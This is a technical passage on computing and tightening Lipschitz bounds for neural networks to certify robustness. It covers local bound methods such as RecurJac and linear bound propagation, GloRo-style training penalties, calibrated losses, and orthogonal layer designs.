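But a language model's input is made of tokens from a finite set, so two different texts can't be arbitrarily close. If the vectors for any two different tokens are at least 0.001 apart and the outputs for any two texts differ by at most 1,000, the slope between two texts is at most a million. The bound of $10^{264}$ would then be at least 258 orders of magnitude too high for actual text.

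## Bounds over a limited region of inputs

Limiting the size of the inputs gives standard attention a finite Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network has one even without this limit, but restricting its inputs to a small ball can remove most of the slack in the upper bound. A certificate for one image needs a bound only near that image, where many ReLUs either stay on or stay off.

### Neurons that cannot switch

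Take a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, and a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around an input $x_0$. Throughout the ball, the neuron's input stays within

$$w\cdot x_0+b\ \pm\ r\|w\|_2 .$$

If this interval doesn't contain 0, the ReLU is either on or off throughout the ball. Its slope is then exactly 1 or 0, so it adds no uncertainty. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $\|w\|_1$ replaces $\|w\|_2$. With 784 inputs, $\|w\|_1$ can be 28 times as large as $\|w\|_2$, and far fewer neurons then stay fixed at the same radius.

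The function $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, for example, equals $x$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1 on any interval. In a ball around $x=1$ with a radius below 1, the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so the bound is also 1. Once the radius exceeds 1, both ReLUs can switch and the bound rises to 2.

When every ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout the ball, the network is linear there, and the Jacobian norm at the centre is the exact local constant. For almost every centre, this happens at some positive radius, because the network has finitely many neurons and none of them receives an input of exactly 0. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work that tightens local bounds by capping each ReLU's output at a learned value, and reports that this also improved certified robustness. A capped ReLU is flat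 above its cap, so large inputs can fix its slope at 0.

A local bound can also fall because the function is less steep in the ball. The exact constant of Splittgerber's larger MaxMin wine network is the same over the cube $[-1,1]^{11}$ as over all inputs, but about a fifth lower over $[-0.1,0.1]^{11}$. If a local bound on this network fell by much more than a fifth over the smaller cube, the rest of the fall would come from a reduction in the bound's slack.

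### Intervals for each entry of the Jacobian

FastLip, another 2018 method from Weng and colleagues, starts with an interval for every neuron's input and converts it into an interval $[l_r,u_r]$ for the neuron's slope $s_r$. With one hidden layer, each entry of the Jacobian is

$$J_{jk}=\sum_r s_r\,(M_2)_{jr}(M_1)_{rk} .$$

The value is largest when $s_r=u_r$ wherever the product of the two weights is positive and $s_r=l_r$ wherever it is negative, and smallest when these choices are reversed. As in LipBaB's first step, the certified bound is the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values.

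In deeper networks, intervals multiply other intervals, so the uncertainty compounds. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reduces this effect by working backwards from the output. If the derivative with respect to a neuron's output has a known sign, the worst slope for that neuron must be one end of its interval. RecurJac fixes the slope at that end, multiplies the weight matrices on either side together, and repeats the procedure on the resulting shallower network. It uses plain intervals only for neurons whose derivative could have either sign.

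A small example shows what the merging gains:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+5)\big).$$

If both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, the inner ReLUs are always on and $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$, so the $\ell_\infty$ constant is 2. The outer ReLU can switch, so its slope $s$ lies anywhere in $[0,1]$. The derivatives with respect to the two inner outputs are $s$ and $-s$. Passing them back as the separate intervals $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$ puts the derivative in $x_1$ in $[-1,1]$ and the derivative in $x_2$ in $[0,2]$, which gives a bound of 3. But the derivative in $x_1$ is $s-s=0$. RecurJac merges the weights first, so the two terms cancel and the bound is 2.

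Zhang and colleagues tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 5 to 10 layers, using $\ell_\infty$ balls around one random image from each dataset. In small balls, RecurJac's bounds were up to a hundred times lower than FastLip's. As the radius grew, the bounds levelled off, because once every neuron's slope can take its full range of values, enlarging the ball adds no uncertainty. The final value is a valid global bound, and on these networks it was orders of magnitude below the layer product.

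Zhang and colleagues also used the intervals to find balls in which the gradient cannot be zero. For MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, the largest such ball shrank steadily as depth increased from two layers to ten. They take this as a sign that deeper networks are harder to search for adversarial examples. But the shrinkage may also reflect wider intervals, since an interval can contain 0 even if the derivative never reaches 0.

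### Lines instead of intervals

Shi, Wang and colleagues improve on RecurJac's treatment of uncertain signs in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. Suppose a derivative $J$ lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, and the ReLU it passes through has an unknown slope $s$ between 0 and 1. RecurJac uses only the fact that $sJ$ lies between $L$ and $U$. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines:

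$$\frac{-L\,(J-U)}{U-L}\ \le\ sJ\ \le\ \frac{U\,(J-L)}{U-L}.$$

For $L=-1.5$ and $U=1.5$, the interval is 3 wide, while the lines are 1.5 apart at every value of $J$. The lines also keep $J$ in the formula, so terms that depend on $J$ can cancel in later steps. If time allows, the method then splits on undecided ReLUs to tighten the result, as LipBaB does.

Shi and colleagues varied the radius of the input ball on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm throughout. LipMIP computed the exact Lipschitz constant for the two smallest balls.

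| Radius | Exact constant | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not finished | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not finished | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

A larger ball contains the smaller ones, so its true constant is at least 15.71. At radius 0.1, the constant is between 15.71 and 16.30, so the bound with splitting is at most 4% too high. At radius 0.2, the constant is between 15.71 and 32.70, and RecurJac's bound is at least about twice the true constant.

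The layer product, 33.02 at every radius, is lower than two of the three local bounds at radius 0.2. Intervals for the Jacobian's entries can't give an $\ell_\infty$ bound above the product of the layers' $\ell_\infty$ norms, so 33.02 is probably a different global bound, computed from spectral norms and converted to $\ell_\infty$. The global and local bounds are both valid, so a user can compute both and keep the smaller.

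In deeper networks, local information helps only within a smaller radius. At radius 0.1, with eight layers of 32 neurons, RecurJac gave a bound of 195, the layer product gave 181, and the linear bounds gave 36. With two layers, RecurJac's bound of 15.45 was slightly tighter than the 16.00 from the linear bounds. Shi and colleagues prove that their lines are the tightest possible for a single neuron, but this doesn't guarantee the tightest bound for the whole network.

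The method also works on image classifiers that are too large for LipMIP and LipSDP. The next table gives averages over 100 test images, computed without splitting. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
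| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The linear bounds are 5 to 3,500 times lower than the layer product. These factors don't measure how loose the layer product is as a global bound, because the network may be steeper outside the balls. The comparison also doesn't include any slopes found in the networks, so it doesn't show how loose the linear bounds are. Splitting for a minute lowered the first MNIST bound from 688 to 397, but the second only from 5,473 to 5,459. Shi and colleagues say that their method can't yet handle networks with tens of convolutional layers, and that the bounds may become much looser in the Euclidean norm.

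### Local slopes in the semidefinite program

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses the Euclidean norm. Xu and Sivaranjani extend their layer-by-layer version of LipSDP by replacing the general slope interval, such as $[0,1]$ for ReLU, with one that holds for each neuron in the ball. They get the neuron's range from the same computation. When the algorithm reaches layer $i$, the matrix $P_{i-1}$ already summarises the earlier layers, and

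$$\sqrt{\big(M_iP_{i-1}^{-1}M_i^\top\big)_{jj}}$$

bounds how fast the input to neuron $j$ can change as the network's input moves. Multiplying by the radius gives the farthest that the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. The algorithm narrows the slope interval accordingly, solves the small semidefinite program for that layer and moves on. If every slope in a layer is fixed, it merges the weight matrices on either side, so the layer adds no slack.

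Xu and Sivaranjani tested random networks with five inputs, 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLUs, whose slope was 0.01 for negative inputs. They shrank the ball in steps of five and compared each bound with the slope at the centre. The table gives the gap ratios for their most accurate variant.

| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | $1.2\times10^{9}$ | $2.7\times10^{19}$ |
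| 1 | 39 | $6.1\times10^{8}$ | $2.2\times10^{19}$ |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | $5.5\times10^{7}$ | $1.5\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.008 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.0016 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.00032 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the smallest radius, the upper bound equals the slope at the centre, so both are exact. On the 30-layer network, the upper bound falls by a factor of nine million between radius 0.2 and radius 0.04, probably because fixing the early neurons lowers the bound on how far later neurons can move, which fixes those as well. By the same mechanism, a larger ball leaves more early neurons unfixed, which raises the bound on later neurons and leaves more of them unfixed too. The huge ratios at large radii may also be partly due to lower bounds that are too low. With only five inputs, a search through the ball would have been a useful check.

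The 30-layer bound rises slightly, from 0.00211 to 0.00221, when the radius shrinks from 0.008 to 0.0016. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so 0.00211 is a valid bound for both. The bound from the method's fastest variant never reaches the slope at the centre. Its formula requires the lower end of each positive slope interval to be 0, so the interval for a neuron that is certainly on widens back to $[0,1]$. On the five-layer network, this bound is still 44 times too high even in the smallest ball.

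The gain from restricting inputs to a ball can vary widely between networks. At radius 1, Xu and Sivaranjani also tested 20 random networks with 30 to 70 layers and ELU activations. The most accurate variant gave bounds below 0.01 on 12 of them and above 50 on the other eight. On those eight, the bound was only 1.3 to 14 times lower than ECLipsE's global bound. On 20 smaller ReLU networks, also at radius 1, LipSDP-Neuron gave a smaller upper bound than the local method in 11 cases, although it does not use the ball. It chooses the multipliers for all layers together, which can tighten the bound more than restricting the inputs does.

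### Trained networks and useful radii

Xu and Sivaranjani also trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons and bounded its local constant around 20 images, using the variant with one multiplier per layer. At a Euclidean radius of 1/2, the bound was 78.71 for essentially every image, so the ball was too large for its location to matter. The bound fell to about 72 at radius 1/16, about 41 at 1/64 and typically between 15 and 21 at 1/256, where it was still falling. ELU's slope changes continuously for negative inputs, so the slope intervals narrow gradually as the ball shrinks instead of becoming exact all at once.

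The smallest of these balls has little practical use because different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart, so a ball of radius 1/256 around one contains no other. The ball must be large enough to contain the disturbances the certificate is meant to cover, but small enough to keep the bound low. If a bound $U(r)$ holds only within radius $r$, the certified radius can't exceed $r$.

Zhang and colleagues get more out of the same bounds by using nested balls. Moving from the centre to a point at distance $R$ changes the output by at most

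$$\int_0^R U(t)\,dt\ \le\ R\,U(R),$$

because the first part of the path stays in smaller balls with lower bounds. If $U$ is 1 up to distance 0.1 and 10 from there to 0.2, the integral is 1.1, while the largest ball alone gives 2. With 30 nested balls, RecurJac certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0226 against the runner-up class on an ordinary three-layer MNIST network, compared with 0.0180 for FastLip. On a four-layer network trained on adversarial examples, the figures were 0.0735 and 0.0423.

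On a second MNIST network, trained with a penalty on the Jacobian, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports an average certified radius 6.14 times the radius obtained from the layer product. Part of that gain may come from the semidefinite method, which can give a tighter bound than the layer product even without local information.

### One ball at a time

A local bound must be recomputed for every new input. Shi and colleagues' method took 137 seconds per image on average on the six-layer TinyImageNet network, so 10,000 images would take about 16 days on the same hardware. RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one bound on a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, and a certificate with 30 nested balls requires 30 such bounds. With a global bound, each new certificate requires only one pass through the network and a division.

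The largest local bound over a dataset also isn't necessarily a global bound. For the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)$, the local constant is 0 on both the ball of radius 0.5 around $-1$ and the one around 1, but the outputs at the two centres differ by 0.01, and the slope between the balls reaches 1.

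## Training with a penalty on the layer-product bound

On an ordinary network, a global bound is usually too large to certify anything useful. GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues, addresses this by computing the layer product at every training step and making the loss increase with it. On MNIST, this reduced the gap ratio from about 390 to 1.2.

### From layer norms to a loss

Each training step first estimates the spectral norm of every weight matrix by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Leino and colleagues use between one and ten rounds per step and start from the previous step's vector, since the weights have hardly changed. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, so they run the iteration to convergence after training and before certification.

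Suppose the network predicts class $j$. For each rival class $i$, let $K_{ij}$ be the layer-product bound on how fast the lead $f_j-f_i$ can change. GloRo adds one more output to the network:

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\big(f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ij}\big).$$

If $f_j(x)$ is larger than $f_\bot(x)$, it exceeds the score of every other class $i$ by more than $\varepsilon K_{ij}$, so no change to $x$ of length $\varepsilon$ or less can alter the prediction. Otherwise the network outputs "cannot certify".

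The simplest version of training treats the new output as an extra class that is never the correct label and applies the usual cross-entropy loss. Take two classes with scores 3 and 1, where the first is correct, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. If $K=2$, the extra score is 2, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 67%. If $K=6$, the extra score is 4, the probability drops to 26%, and the network can't certify its answer. In general, the derivative of the loss with respect to $K$ is

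$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial K}=\varepsilon\,p_\bot ,$$

where $p_\bot$ is the probability of "cannot certify". The push towards a smaller bound is therefore strongest on images that the network can't certify, and it grows with the radius.

A small bound is useful only if the leads don't shrink with it. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still give certificates close to zero if its training doesn't take the leads into account. GloRo's loss accounts for both the bound and the leads. For their best networks, Leino and colleagues used a variant that adds the ordinary cross-entropy to a penalty on how much the extra output changes the predicted probabilities. The weight on the penalty controls the balance between accuracy and certification.

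An earlier method by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) adds $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon K$ to the score of every wrong class. This penalises an image even for classes that score far below the correct one, whereas GloRo's single extra output depends mainly on the highest-scoring wrong class. The older method certified 38% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 51% for GloRo with ReLU. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate papers with different training setups.

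### The gap after training

Leino and colleagues trained networks with ReLU and with MinMax, the pair-sorting activation also called MaxMin. They found the lower bounds by gradient ascent on pairs of points.

| Data | Training | Upper bound | Found lower bound | Gap ratio | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 390 | 0.3% |
| MNIST | GloRo, ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 94% |
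| MNIST | GloRo, MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 70% |
| TinyImageNet | ordinary | 22 million | 360 | 61,000 | 0.002% |
| TinyImageNet | GloRo, ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| TinyImageNet | GloRo, MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 47% |

On MNIST, the MinMax network's upper bound is about 23,000 times lower than the ordinary network's, while the steepest slope found is 74 times lower. Training made the function flatter and tightened the bound. If the search missed much steeper points on the ordinary network, flattening accounts for more of the drop in the bound. The search can't have missed much steeper points on the GloRo network, because its true constant lies between 1.9 and 2.3.

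Tightness falls from 83% on MNIST to 47% on TinyImageNet. Leino and colleagues point to the difficulty of searching among more inputs (12,288 instead of 784) and to power iteration. They say they used fewer rounds of it on the larger datasets to save time, and that more rounds might have produced tighter bounds. But they report using five rounds per step for every MinMax network, so the second explanation fits only the ReLU networks, which used ten rounds on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10 and five or one on TinyImageNet.

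Two experiments could separate these causes. One is to keep the trained network fixed and search from more starting pairs for more steps. If this finds a steeper slope, the first search missed it. The other is to retrain with more rounds of power iteration and repeat the same search. Computing a tighter upper bound for the finished network would also help, since any value below 12.5 on TinyImageNet would prove that the layer product is loose.

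The training radius may matter too. It was 1.74 for the MNIST network in the table and 0.141 for the MinMax networks on the other two datasets. The penalty on $K$ is proportional to the radius, so training may have done more to tighten the MNIST network's bound.

Later measurements suggest that input dimension is only part of the explanation. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, retrained GloRo on TinyImageNet and measured a tightness of 53%. On the same dataset, networks with orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector, reached 81% and 85%. Steep places may be easier to find in orthogonal networks because they tend to have more of them. But keeping GloRo's architecture and changing only the loss and its settings also raised the tightness, to between 64% and 73%. All these networks had the same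 number of inputs, so much of the variation probably comes from training.

### Why a penalty can tighten the bound

Rescaling neurons isn't the only way to change the layer product without changing the function. With one hidden layer, the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)$ has a layer product of 2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. No other weights for a single hidden layer can do better: the slope rises by 1 at one kink and falls by 1 at the other, and the layer product can't be smaller than the sum of these changes. With a second hidden layer, however, the ramp can be written as

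$$0.01-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.01-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big).$$

Every weight is now 1 or $-1$, so the layer product is 1, which is exact.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* contains a theorem about this freedom in deep linear networks, which have no activations. Suppose two square matrices must together compute the identity, so $W_2W_1=I$. The true Lipschitz constant is 1. Since $W_2=W_1^{-1}$, the layer product is

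$$\|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2=\|W_1^{-1}\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2=\frac{\text{largest singular value of }W_1}{\text{smallest singular value of }W_1}.$$

This ratio is the condition number of $W_1$. For example, take

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}t&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1/t&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For $t\ge1$ the layer product is $t$. Reducing $t$ from 10 to 1 makes the bound exact without changing the function the network computes. An ordinary loss is therefore constant along this path, so its gradient doesn't move the weights along it. Adding a penalty on the layer product gives a gradient that reduces $t$.

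The argument extends to any number of layers. If $W_L\cdots W_1=I$, the matrices before the last one multiply to $W_L^{-1}$, so the layer product is at least $\|W_L\|_2\|W_L^{-1}\|_2$, the condition number of $W_L$. If the layer product is 1, this condition number must also be 1, so $W_L$ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Repeating the argument shows the same for every other layer. Conversely, if all the matrices have this form, the layer product is 1.

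This suggests penalising each layer's distance from orthogonality directly. Brau and colleagues describe such a method, Parseval networks, which adds a multiple of $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because training balances this term against the classification loss, the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, and their norms may exceed 1.

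*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proposes a general rule that goes beyond its theorem: "In overparameterized networks, the trivial bound becomes tight when penalized." It cites GloRo's results as an example. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, where there is less freedom to lower the layer product. In the paper's MNIST network, for instance, rescaling neurons lowered the product by less than a fifth.

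A penalty can also tighten the bound by changing the function away from the data. Any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs that computes $x$ on the whole line has a layer product of at least 2. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)-5$ has a layer product of 1 and equals $x$ for every input above $-5$. If no training input lies below $-5$, this network fits the data as well as one that computes $x$ everywhere, and its tighter bound gives it a smaller penalty.

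### Penalties on other quantities

Training against a different upper bound can leave the layer product loose. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) trained networks with LipLT, the bound that splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. On their MNIST network, the LipLT bound for the margin between two classes averages 64 and the layer-product bound averages 266, so the layer product is at least about four times too high on average. At a radius of 1.58, the layer product certifies barely 1% of the test images, while LipLT certifies 63%. Fazlyab and colleagues don't report attained lower bounds, so it is unknown how tight LipLT is on these networks.

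Penalising measured slopes can make a network flatter near its data, but it doesn't provide a certificate. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises the slope between training points and random neighbours. Giving the penalty more weight reduces the share of sampled pairs that exceed the requested slope. Steeper pairs may exist outside the sample, so the paper claims only empirical robustness. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) similarly reports that adding noise during training lowers estimated local slopes, but that such estimates can't certify a radius. The MNIST network trained with a Jacobian penalty in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* still had a layer product of 236.

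However, a penalty on the layer product can help other kinds of certificates. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, applied GloRo-style training to a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. The layer product of their largest decoder fell from 215.6 to 25.5. They then certified its reconstruction error by bound propagation, which passes ranges of possible values through the network. The bound on the mean absolute error fell from above 1 at every noise level to 0.08. Smaller layer norms probably help because they limit how much these ranges can widen at each layer.

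In tests with radio hardware, Le and colleagues observed a worst reconstruction error of 0.082, against a certified bound of 0.128. The bound is therefore at most 1.6 times the true worst-case error, though this ratio doesn't measure how tight the layer product is.

### One global bound instead of many local ones

Even an exact global constant may be much larger than the slope near a particular image. Leino and colleagues prove that this need not reduce the number of images a classifier can certify. If a two-class network certifies every point in a finite set $S$ at radius $\varepsilon$ using local constants, then another function gives the same predictions on $S$ and certifies the same points with a single global constant.

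The proof constructs that function. Two points in $S$ with different predictions must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon$ of both and would need two labels. Now give every location the label of its nearest point in $S$, and let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary between the labels. Define

$$g(x)=\pm\frac{d(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

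with the sign set by the label. Moving by one unit changes the distance to the boundary by at most one unit, so $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\varepsilon$. This also holds across the boundary, where $g$ is 0.

We still need to check that the points in $S$ are far enough from the boundary. Any boundary point is equally far from two nearest points of $S$ with different labels. Those two are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so each is more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary point, and every other point in $S$ is at least as far away. Hence $|g|>1$ on all of $S$. The global constant certifies every point in $S$ because its product with $\varepsilon$ is at most 1.

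The theorem does not cover accuracy on new images, because $g$ is a nearest-neighbour rule built from a known set of points. Leino and colleagues also note that training may not find such a function, and that the layer product may be loose even if it does.

The slope of $g$ is the same almost everywhere, but the slope of a GloRo network varies more. On the MNIST network with MinMax, the steepest slope found in a ball around a test image averages 0.8, about 35% of the global upper bound of 2.3. The ratio is 23% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on TinyImageNet. These averages come from searches, so the true local constants may be higher, but local bounds could probably still certify more images than the global bound.

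A loose bound can lower verified-robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. On MNIST at radius 1.58, GloRo's VRA is 62.8%, but 81.9% of the test images keep the correct label under attack. The 19-point difference may come from robust images that the global bound can't certify, or from images that a stronger attack would break. Using the exact global constant would enlarge each certified radius by at most about 21%, since the upper bound is 2.3 and the exact constant is at least 1.9.

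Leino and colleagues calculated that replacing the upper bound with the lower bound they found would raise VRA on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. This is the most that the exact global constant could achieve on this network, though it isn't a valid certificate. Accuracy under attack is 69%, so the remaining gap of at least five percentage points comes from the lack of local information or from weaknesses in the attack.

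GloRo has also been compared with BCP, a 2020 method by Lee, Lee and Park that trains against local bounds. With MinMax, GloRo has the higher VRA on all three datasets. BCP uses ReLU, however, and much of GloRo's advantage disappears when it uses ReLU too:

| Data and radius | BCP, local bound | GloRo, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 47.9% | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 51.3% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
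| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 22.4% |

GloRo is much faster than BCP in either case. On CIFAR-10, the MinMax version takes 6.9 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 47.5 for BCP and 1.8 for ordinary training. It certifies the whole test set in 0.4 seconds, while BCP takes 5.8.

### The cost in accuracy

The accuracy cost depends strongly on the dataset and the radius. These are the results for GloRo with MinMax:

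| Data and radius | Ordinary network, clean | GloRo, clean | GloRo, under attack | GloRo, VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on unchanged images falls by almost nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 but hardly changes on TinyImageNet. The layer-product bound certifies none of the ordinary networks' predictions at these radii.

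Accuracy falls further with ReLU, to between 68% and 71% on CIFAR-10, depending on the loss function. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the ReLU network has a tighter bound than the MinMax network (94% against 83%) but a lower VRA (at most 52% against 63%). Tightness alone is a poor goal, because a network that gives every input the same scores would have an exact bound of 0 and certify nothing.

Losch and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy loss to the loss function. The usual logistic curve has a fixed width in units of the network's score. If training makes $K$ small, the scores can't spread out enough to reach the flat ends of the curve, and some points stay too close to the decision boundary. Reducing $K$ further can make the boundary too smooth to fit the data.

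Their alternative measures everything in input distance. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ and a single score $f$, the main term of the loss is

$$-\log h\!\left(\frac{y f(x)/K-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\varepsilon}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

where $h$ is the logistic function. For a correctly classified point, $yf(x)/K$ is its certified radius. The parameter $p$ controls how strongly the loss penalises points whose certified radius is below the target $\varepsilon$. A larger $p$ makes the curve wider and the penalty milder. Multiplying every score by 100 also multiplies $K$ by 100, so this term doesn't change. A second term, $\lambda K^2$ with a small weight, stops $K$ from growing without limit.

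Losch and colleagues compared the two losses on the same architectures, at a radius of 36/255:

| Data | Loss | Clean accuracy | VRA | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | calibrated | 77.6% | 61.3% | 78% |
| TinyImageNet | GloRo, retrained | 39.5% | 23.9% | 53% |
| TinyImageNet | calibrated, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 39.8% | 25.9% | 64% |
| TinyImageNet | calibrated, $\varepsilon=1$ | 33.5% | 25.3% | 73% |

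The calibrated CIFAR-10 network has an upper bound of 709, compared with 15.8 for GloRo, but it certifies more images because the gaps between its top two scores are larger by an even greater factor. A Lipschitz bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the network's scores.

In the last two rows, doubling the target radius and raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.025 tightens the bound but lowers accuracy by six percentage points. VRA falls slightly at the small test radius and rises from 10.7% to 13.8% at a radius three times as large. Raising $p$ involves a similar trade-off on another CIFAR-10 network, where clean accuracy falls from 80% to 68% as $p$ increases from 0.01 to 0.8, while VRA peaks at 61.9% when $p=0.4$.

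A two-dimensional example shows that some of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Losch and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on two interlocking crescents of points separated by a known margin. It is possible to classify every point correctly and certify it at that margin, and a network trained with the calibrated loss does so. A network trained with GloRo fails to certify some points, and when the target margin is larger than the true one, its decision boundary eventually becomes almost straight.

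Another way to control the trade-off is to choose the final bound in advance. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* adds $\mu\hat K$ to the loss, where $\hat K$ is the layer product, and multiplies $\mu$ by $\hat K/L^*$ every 200 steps, so the penalty's weight rises when the bound exceeds the target $L^*$. On MNIST, test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method compared and every target from 10 to 100.

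Networks with similar accuracy can have very different certified radii. For a ReLU network with a target bound of 10, the typical training loss was 0.0033, which corresponds to a lead of about 5.7 and a certified radius of about 0.40. With a target of 100, the loss fell to $1.5\times10^{-8}$ and the lead rose to about 18, but the radius was only 0.13 because the bound grew tenfold while the lead only tripled. Replacing ReLU with pairs of sine and cosine functions at the target of 10 reduced the loss to 0.00055, enough for a radius of about 0.53.

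A Lipschitz penalty doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) penalise the LipSDP bound of networks with one hidden layer. They start from a trained network and fix its output weights, the semidefinite program's multipliers and the pattern of active neurons on the training data. The remaining problem is convex, so a solver can find its best solution, which is never worse than the starting network on the combined objective of prediction error and Lipschitz penalty. On some regression datasets, the resulting networks were more accurate and more robust to attacks, possibly because the penalty reduced overfitting.

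## Networks built to have a fixed Lipschitz bound

Some designs fix the Lipschitz bound before training, whereas a penalty encourages a small layer product whose final value depends on training. These designs compute each layer's weights from free parameters with a formula that keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so the bound holds whatever values training gives those parameters. Scaling the input or output by 10 then gives a bound of 10. In a direct comparison of four such designs on a toy problem, the steepest slope found ranged from 45% to 99.9% of the bound.

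### Limiting the linear layers

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This makes the product of the layers' spectral norms 1, but each matrix's other singular values can be smaller than 1. A change that is not aligned with the top singular directions may therefore shrink at every layer.

Orthogonal layers set all the singular values to 1. If $W^\top W=I$, the layer preserves every distance:

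$$\|W(x-y)\|^2=(x-y)^\top W^\top W(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2 .$$

Luo and colleagues describe three ways to build an orthogonal matrix. Two start from a matrix $B$ with $B^\top=-B$ and compute either the matrix exponential $e^B$ or the Cayley transform $(I+\tfrac12B)(I-\tfrac12B)^{-1}$, both of which are always orthogonal. The third, Björck's iteration, repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big)$. Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$, so a value that starts below 1 never exceeds 1. For example, 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

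A layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some input directions to zero, so it can't preserve every distance. Its rows can still be orthonormal, which keeps its norm at 1.

Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, avoid the cost of exact orthogonality. They rescale the columns of a free matrix $V$:

$$W=VT^{-1/2},\qquad T_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(V^\top V)_{ij}\big| .$$

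By Gershgorin's circle theorem, $T-V^\top V$ has no negative eigenvalue, so

$$\|Wx\|^2=x^\top T^{-1/2}\,V^\top V\,T^{-1/2}x\le\|x\|^2 .$$

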